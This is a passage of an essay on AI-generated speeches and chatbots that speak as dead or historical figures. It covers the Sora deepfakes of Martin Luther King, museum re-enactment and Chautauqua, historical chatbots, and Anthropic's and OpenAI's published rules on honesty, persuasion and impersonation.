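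The study also found that the realism of the videos moved people and led some to misunderstand the basics of the technology. Some of the approval may therefore have come from viewers who were unclear about what they were watching. People who comment on a campaign are also not a fair sample of those who see it, and Lu and Chu's American experiment found that similar videos lowered support for policy changes. Although viewers can judge whether a cause is good, they cannot know whether these particular women would have agreed to speak for it.

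Calling the speech a fiction or a memorial helps most when the writer stays close to what happened. The women in the Israeli videos told stories about their own lives, but a memorial in which Gandhi praises vaccination would have to leave out one of his most painful decisions.

### Martin Luther King on Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, with an app for sharing clips on 30 September 2025. Users had to give permission before others could make videos of them, but people could depict many dead celebrities and historical figures without asking anyone. Within three weeks, fake videos of King had spread widely on social media. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes clips of him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes.

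Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, Bernice King, asked people to stop the deepfakes of him. She wrote that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). She added that her father had never held elected office and that his image did not belong to the public.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced in a joint statement that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request. The Christian Post's *OpenAI blocks user generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr* quotes the company's view that there are "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". The statement added that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, and that estates could ask OpenAI to keep a person out of Sora. The AI ethics council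 of Operation HOPE, an American non-profit, says it acted as an intermediary between the two sides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-chairs the council.

An opt-out protects people whose heirs are watching for misuse. King had an organised estate and a daughter who is a lawyer, but Franklin has neither, and most of the dead have nobody with the time to search an app on their behalf. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that acting only after a complaint fitted OpenAI's habit of "asking forgiveness, not permission".

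The clips may also have wronged people other than King. *On Time, (In)equality, and Death*, a law article about the dead victims of mass horrors, argues that living people can become complicit in past oppression by dishonouring the memory of those who suffered it. Exploiting the images of a group can shrink that group's place in a nation's memory. A video that turns King into a racist joke does this directly, whether or not he can be harmed. Ted Perry's kindly version of Chief Seattle did something similar by hiding the real man, who had signed away his people's land and lost their support.

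Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice OpenAI added to its launch announcement, so estates no longer have an app from which to withdraw anyone. In October 2026 *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, by the technology news site The Information, described a plan to bring Sora back. A Chinese account of that reporting, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), says OpenAI was discussing letting a start-up for film-makers adapt the model and sell products based on it. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The two companies had not settled how much access the start-up would get. OpenAI's promises to King's estate about its own app would not automatically bind another company.

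### What a family can agree to

The joint statement was about King's likeness, meaning his face and voice. Suppose his estate licensed a video in which he supports a health bill. The film-makers would have permission to use his likeness, but King would still have no opinion on the bill. His estate couldn't supply one for him, just as an executor who can sell a dead woman's house and publish her letters can't vote for her.

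Relatives often know things about a person that no archive contains, so they may be the best judges of what he would have said. They can share that knowledge in their own names. Bernice King, for example, can tell an audience what her father believed about poverty without an AI-generated video of him saying it.

Relying on a family's refusal is safer than relying on its permission, because when the family refuses, nobody adds to what the dead person said. But an estate could also use refusals to block satire or a critical documentary, and estates have financial interests to protect as well as memories. Elvis Presley's estate is suing the AI music company Suno over alleged copyright and voice rights violations that it values at more than $202 million, and has filed 114 recordings as examples, according to IBTimes UK's *Elvis Estate Adds 114 AI Music Examples to Suno Lawsuit* (2026).

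People can also decide for themselves while they are alive. In 2023 the singer Dolly Parton said, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* (Novak, 2026) reports that after she died in August 2026, fans posted AI-made images, videos and songs as tributes, and her sister Stella asked them to stop. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, the tributes set back an interest that Parton had stated very clearly. Another person might instead invite their children to write speeches in their voice after they die. The children would then have permission to use the voice, but the person may not have agreed with every speech.

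The courtroom video of Christopher Pelkey shows how carefully a relative can speak for the dead. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, and *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel where she was still discussing the case. In the video, Pelkey forgives the man who shot him. Wales had not forgiven him, and the family wanted the maximum sentence. She wrote what she thought her brother would say even though it didn't help her side, which is strong evidence that she was trying to be fair to him. Oliver's parents may have been just as faithful to their son, but his message matched their campaign, so an outsider can't tell whether they were.

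Even so, a judge was about to decide how long a man would spend in prison, and no lawyer can cross-examine an avatar. Wales could have told the court herself that her brother would have forgiven his killer. The judge would have had the same information from a person who could answer questions about it.

### Writers who are still alive

The software company Grammarly did something similar to living people in August 2025, when it launched "Expert Review", which gave users AI-generated advice on their drafts under the names of well-known writers and academics. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* lists Stephen King, the journalist Kara Swisher and the late astronomer Carl Sagan among them. None of the writers had consented. The investigative reporter Julia Angwin found that the advice under her name included adding an anecdote about a fictional person, which she said could end a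 journalist's career.

Grammarly said in its defence that the suggestions were only "inspired by" the experts' published work. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, called this "garbage" in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He thinks the company used the names to make the feedback seem more credible, and he is surely right, since it could have given the same advice without them. "Inspired by" is also a poor label, because users learn that the expert had some influence on the advice but have to guess how much.

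On 11 March 2026 Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, said it was disabling the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised, said that few people had used it and promised to redesign it. Angwin filed a class action in a federal court in New York the same day, accusing the company of using hundreds of people's names for profit in breach of New York's and California's publicity laws. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the claims had no merit and that the company would fight them.

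Kaag also has an AI version of himself, made with his agreement. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose software draws on his words when readers ask about the book. So he agreed to the opinions as well as the use of his name. A charity can quickly get that kind of consent from a living doctor. It can come close with Franklin by having the chatbot quote him, but Gandhi opposed vaccination, so a chatbot that quoted him would argue against vaccines.

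### The law on likeness after death

American law gives the dead only patchy protection. *A Right to Be Left Dead* explains that courts have traditionally assumed the right to privacy ends at death, because the dead can't feel embarrassed. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or image, varies by state. In some states it passes to the heirs, who can license a speech that the dead person would have hated. In California it lasts for 70 years after death, a term that would have expired in 1860 for Franklin and in 2018 for Gandhi, but would protect King until 2038. Even during that term, a speech about vaccines that a charity distributes for free might not count as commercial use. In 2020 New York created a right to prevent unauthorised computer-generated likenesses of the living and the dead. The Authors Guild wants a federal law, and has asked Congress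 to extend the proposed No Fakes Act, which concerns digital replicas, to the use of authors' names.

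## Historical re-enactment and teaching

Actors speak as George Washington without his permission at Colonial Williamsburg, a museum in the restored colonial capital of Virginia, and few people think they wrong him or deceive the visitors. Museums call this first-person interpretation, which means that a trained interpreter talks to visitors as a historical person. If an AI-made Franklin at a parents' meeting is worse than an actor playing Washington, the way the actors work should show why.

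### First-person interpretation at Williamsburg

The museum began the practice in the summer of 1978, according to Aron's *The Birth of Living History* (2020). The actor Harvey Credle played a drunken runaway servant who talked to passers-by from the pillory. At first the museum preferred unknown people to famous ones, partly because visitors would ask a Founding Father questions that only a learned historian could answer. When Credle did play Patrick Henry, he avoided improvising. "I would make a speech and disappear," he said. The charity's two-minute Franklin video would similarly give a speech and end without taking questions.

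Today's interpreters stay to answer visitors' questions. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *How everyone from Tradespeople to Nation Builders to Carriage Drivers*, about 90% of them hold a certificate that requires a four-day course, a written exam and a graded ten-minute presentation. Preparing to play a famous figure takes much longer. Ron Carnegie had about a year to prepare to play Washington and Kurt Smith had about six months for Jefferson, as they told WYDaily in *Colonial Williamsburg’s Washington, Jefferson, Madison Actors Humanize Historical Figures in Today’s World* (2022). Daniel Cross, who plays Washington at other sites along the East Coast, spends about 90% of his research time on Washington's own words and then improvises, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *America250 Puts Virginia’s Historical Interpreters in the Spotlight* (2026).

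Emily Doherty, an interpreter, writes in Colonial Williamsburg's *5 Things You Didn’t Know About Character Interpretation* that she and her colleagues always have a topic and an educational goal in mind, even when their conversations with visitors seem casual. For example, an interpreter playing a young mother complains about her wayward son to teach visitors about 18th-century education. Two of Doherty's three characters owned slaves, and she voices their opinions although she deeply disagrees with them. She also says "I don't know" fairly often, because she thinks that is better than making something up.

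An actor who stays in character can't easily tell people where the words come from. The American Alliance of Museums' *At The Colonial Williamsburg Foundation the Play's the Thing* (2023) explains how the museum dealt with this in *Intersections 1781*, a 20-minute street play. A British officer offers an enslaved man named Mingo his freedom if he joins the navy, then uses him to seize Samuel, a free Black man. Local records contain both men's names but very little else about them, so the playwright had to invent most of what they say. The script has footnotes, but the audience never sees them, so a narrator steps out of the 18th century several times to explain what the records contain. At the end she tells the audience that Samuel does not appear in the records again. Without her, visitors might think both men were fictional or that every line was historical.

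### Questions the figure never faced

Cross says the hardest questions are about what Washington would think of something today. Carnegie has the same problem and says there is no way to answer "without going through my filter", so any guess about Washington's opinion is "going to be what I think".

Interpreters usually avoid questions about present-day politics while in character. When a visitor asked Carnegie, who was playing Washington, whom he would support in the 2024 presidential race, he pretended not to understand the word "race" and said that gentlemen stand for election rather than run for it. In CBS News' *What Colonial Williamsburg may teach us about politics today*, the journalist Ted Koppel pressed Katherine Pittman, who plays Martha Washington, on immigration. She replied that this was the argument in his time and that she could speak only for hers.

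She didn't always keep to that. On abortion, Pittman's Martha Washington described the herbal remedies women of the period shared, then added that her husband "would be in full support of whatever I wanted to do" with her own person. The remedies are social history, but the remark about her husband sounds much more like a present-day slogan, and she cited nothing George Washington had written to support it.

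The interpreters are more confident about disease. Washington had his whole army inoculated against smallpox, and Carnegie told WYDaily that Washington wouldn't have had trouble with "any of the actions" people were taking against COVID-19. The charity wants to make the same inference from Franklin, and Carnegie takes it too far. Washington's order shows what he thought about protecting an army, but not what he would have thought about closing schools. Still, Carnegie said this to a reporter under his own name, so readers could see whose opinion it was. Smith pointed out that Jefferson worked out how to make smallpox vaccine last longer by keeping it cold. If the charity wants a Founding Father who knew about vaccination itself, Jefferson would suit it better than Franklin.

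### Chautauqua

The original Chautauqua movement began in 1874 near Lake Chautauqua in New York and brought lectures and concerts to small American towns until radio and film replaced it in the 1930s. Everett Albers of the North Dakota Humanities Council helped revive it in a new form in the 1970s. According to Colorado Humanities' *Chautauqua Living History*, a scholar in costume usually gives an unscripted monologue as a historical figure, answers questions in character, and then steps out of character to answer more as a scholar.

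Albers said in *Under the Big Top* (Lasner, 2002) that he wanted "scholars in the humanities, not actors". Williamsburg has found it easier to teach actors history than to teach historians acting, but a Chautauqua performer has to manage the last part of the evening out of character.

That last part was added later. Clay Jenkinson, who plays Jefferson, recalls in Lee's *Big Top in a Small Town* that the revival started with one-person shows, and that the performers soon realised they were wasting the chance to teach. At a Denver high school, a young Black man asked him politely, "Do you believe that I'm inferior, Mr. Jefferson?" Jenkinson began to answer from Jefferson's own writings on slavery. Before finishing, he dropped the character and talked to the students as himself, because he thought the question was too important to leave at Jefferson's answer.

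Answering as Jefferson, the performer would have had to either tell the student something ugly or misrepresent Jefferson by giving a decent modern answer. He had to speak as a scholar to say both what Jefferson wrote and that Jefferson was wrong. Visit Enid's *What is Chautauqua?*, a guide to the shows in an Oklahoma town, says the performer finally takes the questions that the subject "couldn't answer — or wouldn't answer truthfully". The audience can also ask how the performer knows something, and can disagree with him without having to argue with Jefferson.

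Some people need this step more than others. Michael Bouman, who ran Missouri's humanities council, said that audiences "really believe" they are hearing Ulysses S. Grant, and that children ask for the character's autograph. He was probably exaggerating about the adults, but evidently not everyone can tell the performer from the character just by seeing a costume and a tent.

Chautauqua also sets one figure against another. In 2002, performers portrayed the explorer William Clark and York, the man he enslaved, on different nights, each giving his own account of the Lewis and Clark expedition. York expected freedom in return for his service and didn't get it. People could ask Clark why his respect for Native American culture hadn't changed his mind about slavery. They had time to think about it, since the performers stayed in town for a week and met them again at the laundromat.

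Re-enactments can still change what audience members decide to do in their own lives. When Ruth Alexander preached as the women's rights campaigner Elizabeth Cady Stanton in a tiny North Dakota town, a rancher's wife loudly told her husband that she would no longer clean the church. This influence seems fair, because Stanton did attack churches for relying on women's work while giving them no say. These stories come from organisers and performers, who naturally remember the successes, so they show what the format can do but not how often it works.

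### Role-play and recorded witnesses

Students give the speeches themselves in Reacting to the Past, a set of role-playing games that Mark Carnes developed at Barnard College in New York in the 1990s. Teachers at more than 350 colleges have used them. A class might spend several weeks debating the removal of the Cherokee in 1835 or the future of Athens in 403 BC. Most students belong to factions with fixed aims, while others, called indeterminates, are open to persuasion. All of them have read documents from the time and know that the speeches are their classmates' work.

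Bledsoe and Richardson (2022), in *Impact of Reacting to the Past and Effect of Role*, surveyed 135 students before and after they played such a game, along with 66 students in similar courses without one. Players' confidence in their academic abilities rose from 3.75 to 4.04 on a five-point scale. In the comparison group it rose from 3.70 to 3.82, a change that could easily be due to chance. Players also reported more engagement and more learning. The indeterminates gained no confidence, though. The researchers had also predicted that players would get better at seeing other people's points of view, but they don't report this benefit. Lecturers chose whether to use the games, so keener teachers may explain part of the difference. Students' impressions of how much they learned are also weak evidence of learning.

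The Hector Research Institute's *Empirical research on Eyewitness Interviews* describes a randomised experiment in Germany in which 962 ninth-grade pupils in 30 classes studied the peaceful revolution in East Germany. An eyewitness from the opposition movement visited ten classes, another ten watched a video of an interview, and the other ten read the transcript. Pupils who met the witness did significantly worse on the test afterwards, but thought the experience had helped their progress much more than the other pupils did. The lessons were meant to teach that every account of the past has a point of view, which may be harder to remember when the account comes from a charming witness in the classroom. In a later trial with 50 teachers and 1,301 pupils, the researchers used two witnesses, one from East Germany and one from West Germany, so that the class could see that each had a perspective.

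Dimensions in Testimony lets people put questions to filmed Holocaust survivors, who may no longer be alive. Pinchas Gutter, the first survivor to take part, answered more than 1,000 questions on film over five days in 2014, according to the USC Shoah Foundation's *How to Engage with Dimensions in Testimony* (2021). The Florida Holocaust Museum's *Dimensions in Testimony* explains that software matches each question to the recorded answer that fits best. The software can select the wrong answer, and a "yes" that Gutter gave to one question would mislead a student who had asked another. But it can't invent a memory for him, and it has no recorded answers about events after the filming.

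In the USC Shoah Foundation's *Evaluation*, students who used the system perceived greater gains than control groups did, including a 90% increase in interest in historical topics and a 68% increase in critical thinking. These are again the students' own impressions, and the organisation that made the system collected them. Given the German result, a test of what the students had learned would be more convincing.

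### Historical chatbots

The app Historical Figures went viral in January 2023. It used ChatGPT to imitate Gandhi, Einstein, Princess Diana and many others, and charged extra for access to Hitler. It was marketed as educational and suitable for anyone over nine. Its developer, Sidhant Chaddha, admitted that ChatGPT's mixture of confidence and inaccuracy was a "dangerous combination". In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva objected that the software hid its sources and gave only one account of events that historians interpret in many ways.

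Developers have since made progress on both complaints. At Lingnan University in Hong Kong, students on two history courses questioned AI versions of figures such as Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary leader, and Gu Hongming, who was sceptical of the 1911 revolution. The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025) describes the system as retrieval-augmented, meaning it looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents before the model writes its answer. Students can hear both men's views of the revolution, much as a Chautauqua audience could hear from both Clark and York.

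Schools use chatbots too. A teacher in Illinois told Education Week (2025) that she had added AI to an assignment in which pupils research a historical figure and dress up as that person. Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education and a member of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, is less keen. In EdSurge's *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (2024), he says he wants high-school students to read journals and other primary sources without "going through a filter". Carnegie also described himself as a filter, but he is one that visitors can see.

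*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models write as people from a given time and place, warns that students can't easily check whether the result is accurate or a caricature. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that just asking the leading models of the day to write as historical people didn't give convincing results. Up to 20% of the outputs, depending on the model, contained disclaimers, such as that the writer was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". The only approach guaranteed to avoid anachronism was to train a model entirely on old books, and the small model the researchers trained this way was much less fluent. Newer models will imitate historical people better, but this will make their anachronisms harder to spot.

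Models also have difficulty saying "I don't know" the way Doherty does. *CHARM* (2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters, using multiple-choice questions that included an option to decline. The models often identified a question as outside the character's knowledge but answered it anyway. A Franklin chatbot that did this would identify a measles vaccine as something Franklin had never heard of, then recommend it in his voice. This is an error in a history lesson, but it is what the charity would be paying for.

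Museums have installed chatbots that speak as historical figures, which some researchers call histobots, including Vincent van Gogh in Paris and Salvador Dalí in Florida. A chatbot of the actress and inventor Hedy Lamarr ran for 25 days at an exhibition in Norway in 2024. Its maker gave a small OpenAI model 64 instructions but no archive to consult. The chatbot was polite and pleasant, but it left out the most important facts of Lamarr's early life. It referred vaguely to a "difficult marriage", although its maker had told it about her first husband's fascist connections, and it avoided Nazism and Lamarr's Jewish ancestry unless visitors asked very precise questions.

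At Denmark's Workers Museum, researchers used a chatbot to give voices to mannequins of striking 19th-century workers, which most visitors had walked past. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) reports that the characters departed from their instructions in 5 of 38 answers. People asked about the workers' feelings and daily lives, which factual articles rarely cover. The researchers therefore based one character on the hero of a historical novel, and testers liked his personal stories better. *If These Walls Could Talk* reports that visitors and staff liked the chatbot more the less the researchers restricted it. A museum that followed its visitors' preferences would therefore move from evidence towards fiction.

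The BBC's writing course with an artificial Agatha Christie is easier to defend. Its makers worked with her estate, and she teaches writing, the subject on which she has most authority, so nobody needs to guess what she would have thought of a modern dispute. Students can try the advice on their own stories and see whether it works, whoever thought of it. Who wrote the sentences matters only if students want to learn how Christie herself worked, and then a lesson should make clear which ones are hers.

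Recent experiments give little reason to expect that students learn more from such figures. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), 36 people watched history videos presented by an AI-generated figure from the period. In some of the videos, the figure had the viewer's own face and voice. Viewers felt more absorbed when they saw themselves, but they scored lower on quizzes. This fits the German trial and the experiments with Einstein and Curie, in which readers remembered more than viewers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is more encouraging about AI in general. Students in eight of its classes questioned simulated people or organisations, but these weren't historical figures. The average class also used AI for three different teaching purposes, so the improvement can't be attributed to role-play. History teachers most need a comparison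 between a chatbot of a famous person and that person's own writings, and none of these experiments made one.

### The Founders Museum

In 2025, ahead of the 250th anniversary of American independence, the White House and PragerU, a conservative non-profit that makes short educational videos, opened the Founders Museum in a government building beside the White House. It has 82 paintings, including portraits of the 56 signers of the Declaration, and more than 40 short AI-generated videos in which people from the period tell their stories. The videos are also online, including the White House's *John Adams* (2025), dated 26 June.

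In one video, the artificial Adams says, "Facts do not care about your feelings." MPR News reports in *‘Founders Museum’ from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* that this is a favourite phrase of conservatives, particularly the commentator Ben Shapiro, who also presents videos for PragerU.

The real Adams said something similar when he defended British soldiers on trial for the Boston Massacre in 1770. He told the jury that "facts are stubborn things", which no wishes or passions could alter. The scriptwriters could argue that they had kept to his general sense, as Thucydides tried to do. But Adams's own phrase is shorter and just as easy to remember. The modern slogan made him sound like a supporter of a present-day movement, and a viewer who knows it might reasonably conclude that Shapiro got it from Adams.

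Brendan Gillis, of the American Historical Association, complained that the videos mix the figures' preserved words with other commentary, so that "it's not always clear" which words the figures said or wrote and which a scriptwriter wrote. The association repeated the complaint on its website. It objected to the method, but William Thomas, its vice president for research, said that many historians would support a project to bring the signers into focus.

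PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, replied that viewers should see the portrayals as "careful interpretations" that draw on letters, speeches and other writings of the period. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Gillis, who was asking what a viewer can tell from the screen. Audiences couldn't see the footnotes to *Intersections 1781* either, which is why Williamsburg added a narrator. Quotation marks in a caption would have shown PragerU's viewers which words were quoted.

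Streit has also defended a PragerU cartoon in which Christopher Columbus plays down slavery. She said it would have been "historically inaccurate" to have him condemn it, and that people should understand historical figures by the standards of their own time. Having Adams use Shapiro's catchphrase is inconsistent with that rule.

The historian Karin Wulf had a different objection, to the video of the revolutionary writer Mercy Otis Warren, in which Warren makes bland remarks about patriotism and liberty. The real Warren was a fierce critic of the founders, and compared America in 1787 to a "restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" who had escaped a parent's authority too soon. A script can misrepresent a person like this without a single false quotation, by leaving out whatever would have annoyed the people commissioning it.

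The White House advertised the use of AI. Visitors knew that a computer had made Adams talk but not who had written his words, and an "AI-generated" label under a talking Franklin has the same weakness. The makers also hoped for a wide audience, and the White House wrote to governors and ambassadors suggesting the exhibit for state capitols, schools and embassies. Streit said she wanted the anniversary to "reignite patriotism".

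Anyone who objects to Adams's catchphrase should also object to Martha Washington's line about abortion, since both make a revered person take a side in a modern argument. The difference is that visitors could argue with Pittman. When she told Koppel she could speak only for her own time, he said, "Oh, cut it out!" and she laughed and told him he had started it.

### How much of this AI can match

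The accepted practices have a visible performer people can question and hold responsible. A written speech has no such person, and a chatbot has only whoever runs it. In *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch*, Hardaker (2026) argues that museums should name people who remain responsible for an AI figure and keep reviewing it after it opens. The article is sponsored content for a company that sells such figures, but the proposal is sensible. Visitors would have someone to complain to, though not someone to question on the spot. Audiences may also need more of an introduction than they do with actors. In Williamsburg's early years, its Black interpreters broke character to introduce themselves as actors until visitors understood the convention, and talking portraits are newer to most people now than actors were then.

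The wig and crowded street are hard to remove from a clip of Carnegie playing Washington, so nobody will mistake it for footage of Washington himself. But someone could write down one of Carnegie's improvised lines and post it as a quotation, and it would then be no safer than a line from a chatbot. Live performance is protected mostly because few people write it down. Of the features of re-enactment, this one carries over worst to chatbots, because their answers are already text and take a second to copy.

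AI could be better than the actors at showing sources. Carnegie can't hold up a letter mid-sentence without spoiling the effect, but a chatbot can show its sources on the screen. A cautious designer could go further and copy Dimensions in Testimony by having the software choose only among sentences Franklin wrote. Parents could ask it about regret and the risks of inoculation. If they asked about measles, it would have to reply that he left nothing on the subject.

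A chatbot can also take more questions than any actor could, from shy people as well as confident ones, and it can step out of character whenever a user asks. That would be a fair imitation of Chautauqua's last step if the chatbot then separated what the figure wrote from what the chatbot had made up. But Jenkinson stopped being Jefferson when a student needed him to, without being asked. Designers would have to build the chatbot to do that and to say "I don't know", and *CHARM* suggests that current models won't do so reliably unprompted. A simpler solution for the charity's meeting is to have a doctor take over when the talking Franklin has finished.

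The makers' aim has little to do with technology. Human interpreters have aims too, and Stanton's sermon persuaded at least one woman to stop cleaning a church. Interpreters are trustworthy because they play the figure even when he embarrasses them, as Jenkinson's Jefferson did in Denver. A Chautauqua scholar could play Gandhi at the parents' meeting, call vaccination a dirty act, take questions about the three children who died at his ashram, and then step out of character to explain why Gandhi was wrong about smallpox. Parents might learn a lot from that. A well-designed AI system could play the same Gandhi, followed by a doctor, but only for a charity willing to let him disagree with it.

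## What an AI system should write when asked

Most people who want a speech by Franklin will type a sentence into a general-purpose model and use whatever comes back, rather than commission a museum chatbot. What the model writes depends partly on rules set by its maker. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, publish theirs.

### The published rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), a long description of the values the company wants them to have, which it expects to keep revising. The document sets a high standard of honesty but applies it only to sincere assertions, which are statements the model makes as its own view of what is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A model that writes a persuasive essay on request, or plays a role,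 is making performative assertions, so it isn't lying. Cicero's speech as Appius Claudius was performative in this sense because the jurors knew the words were Cicero's.

The model has much less freedom when it speaks for itself. It may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Askell and Carlsmith add that these limits apply only to Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude should help a user deceive somebody else is a question about harm, which it answers by weighing such things as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

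Anthropic's customers must also follow its separate *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The *Usage Policy* forbids them to impersonate real people to "falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", or to spread false or misleading medical information. The impersonation rule exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but not good causes. A charity might therefore break the medical rule by posting Gandhi's genuine chapter on smallpox without comment, and would break the impersonation rule by posting sound advice falsely under his name.

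The chatbot in version 4, which plays Franklin and answers each parent's worries, raises another problem. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about someone's medical treatment before the patient receives it. The chatbot could explain how a vaccine works, but if it told a mother that her son should get it, a nurse or doctor would probably have to check the answer first.

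OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, is most specific about politics. Its models must not write anything designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, and users cannot override this rule. They may write persuasive political content for a broad audience. So a model should write a speech for Candidate X, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about his vote. It should give him general arguments and not tailor them closely to him, because otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person it targets. The rule covers only political views, so it might not stop a letter that plays on the same neighbour's fears about vaccines.

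OpenAI also tells its models not to lie, and never to steer users towards the model's own agenda. By default the ban on lying protects third parties as well as users, but a user can lift it with an explicit instruction. For example, the model will make up government statistics for somebody writing a satirical article. This version of the rules dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenagers, and mention no change to the rules on persuasion or lying. The August revision also clarifies how a model should treat false premises, which could help a user who asks for "Gandhi's speech in favour of vaccination" and believes there was one.

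OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from deceit, impersonation and any use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Franklin can't consent, so the likeness rule depends only on whether people would be confused. The company also bans political campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow the model to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to run a public campaign chatbot or produce fake endorsements. If the charity backed a ballot measure on vaccination in schools, its Franklin chatbot would break this rule however clearly it was labelled.

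Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their makers' published standards. Anthropic's best model averaged 84% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old. In Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, two later Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Election misinformation is fairly easy to recognise, though. A harder test would be a request from a sincere charity to attribute a true message to someone who never said it.

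### The person outside the conversation

When a charity employee asks for a speech in Franklin's voice, she knows he never gave it, so the model's words are performative and nobody in the conversation is lying. She then posts the speech without a label, as in version 2, and a parent who never saw the request believes that Franklin recommended vaccines. Whether an assertion is sincere or performative depends on what both speakers know, but the person most likely to be misled is outside the conversation.

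Under Anthropic's approach, the model has to treat the parent's false belief as a possible harm. But a well-meant fake looks fairly harmless when considered alone. The medical advice is correct, it may protect a child, and the employee could have written the speech herself. A model that judged each request separately could decide to help, and the damage would come later, when parents found out and trusted the next campaign less. Askell and Carlsmith do add that they don't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or other deceptive artifacts. This counts against writing the speech if the model can recognize that it will be a fake.

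OpenAI protects third parties by default, but the employee can remove that protection with an instruction. It tells its models to comply with developers "without trying to police the truth", and warns that misleading others with the output may break its usage policies. Both companies therefore rely heavily on customers keeping their promises after the text leaves the conversation.

The model can ask who will hear the speech and whether they will know where it came from. An honest user can answer in ten seconds. A dishonest user can lie, but as Askell and Carlsmith point out, at least part of the responsibility then shifts to them. The model can also write the speech so that a parent who sees only the text can tell it is invented.

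### What changes when the writer is an AI system

Human ghostwriters face the same problem, but they usually know the client and write one speech at a time. A model gives much the same answer to everyone who makes the same request, and it can't check who they are.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and look for the best reply to all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the people asking are curious or want to be safe, and the answer is easy to find, so the model should probably give it. It should be more cautious about a request for step-by-step instructions. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

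Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a two-minute speech in which Franklin urges parents to vaccinate. Of these, 600 are teachers, pupils or curious people, 300 are campaigners who would tell their audience the truth, 80 would post the speech without thinking to label it, and 20 want to pass it off as real. A refusal stops the 20 only until they try another model, and it lets down 900 people who would have done nothing wrong. A bare speech serves the 900 but also gives the other 100 what they need to mislead people. If the model builds a disclosure into the speech and adds a two-sentence introduction, the 900 lose very little, many of the 80 will post an honest version, and the 20 will have to edit the disclosure out.

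An AI system can use the wording of a request to judge who is likely to have sent it. Someone who wants a speech written as a dated letter with 18th-century spelling may be writing a play, but a fake archive reference that would survive a quick search has few innocent uses.

Small influences also add up. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a year with parents who are unsure about a vaccine, and it habitually brings up Franklin's dead son. If this changes one decision in a hundred, a habit nobody chose has changed 100,000 decisions. The result may be good for this vaccine, but the same habit would influence people just as much on a subject where the model was wrong. Askell and Carlsmith similarly warn that a model nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so, and they worry about people's views becoming too alike.

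Historical memory can become too uniform in the same way. A thousand human speechwriters would each invent a different version of Franklin, with different mistakes, but a popular model might give hundreds of charities nearly the same sentence. A parent who searched for it would find it on forty websites and reasonably conclude that Franklin had said it.

A model can also tailor the speech to each listener, which a speaker in a hall can't do. When a hundred parents at a meeting hear the same Franklin, anyone can stand up and object, but no one else can check the private version a chatbot gives each parent. People can also copy the text without its label, as they did with the Chief Seattle script.

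Scale has one advantage for honesty, which is that an AI company could use a single update to make its model put a disclosure in the most quotable line of campaign speeches by default, while nobody could persuade every ghostwriter to do the same.

### The law in the European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A fake Franklin speech that gets a child vaccinated would probably fall outside the ban because the vaccine benefits the child. A related ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social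 or economic situation.

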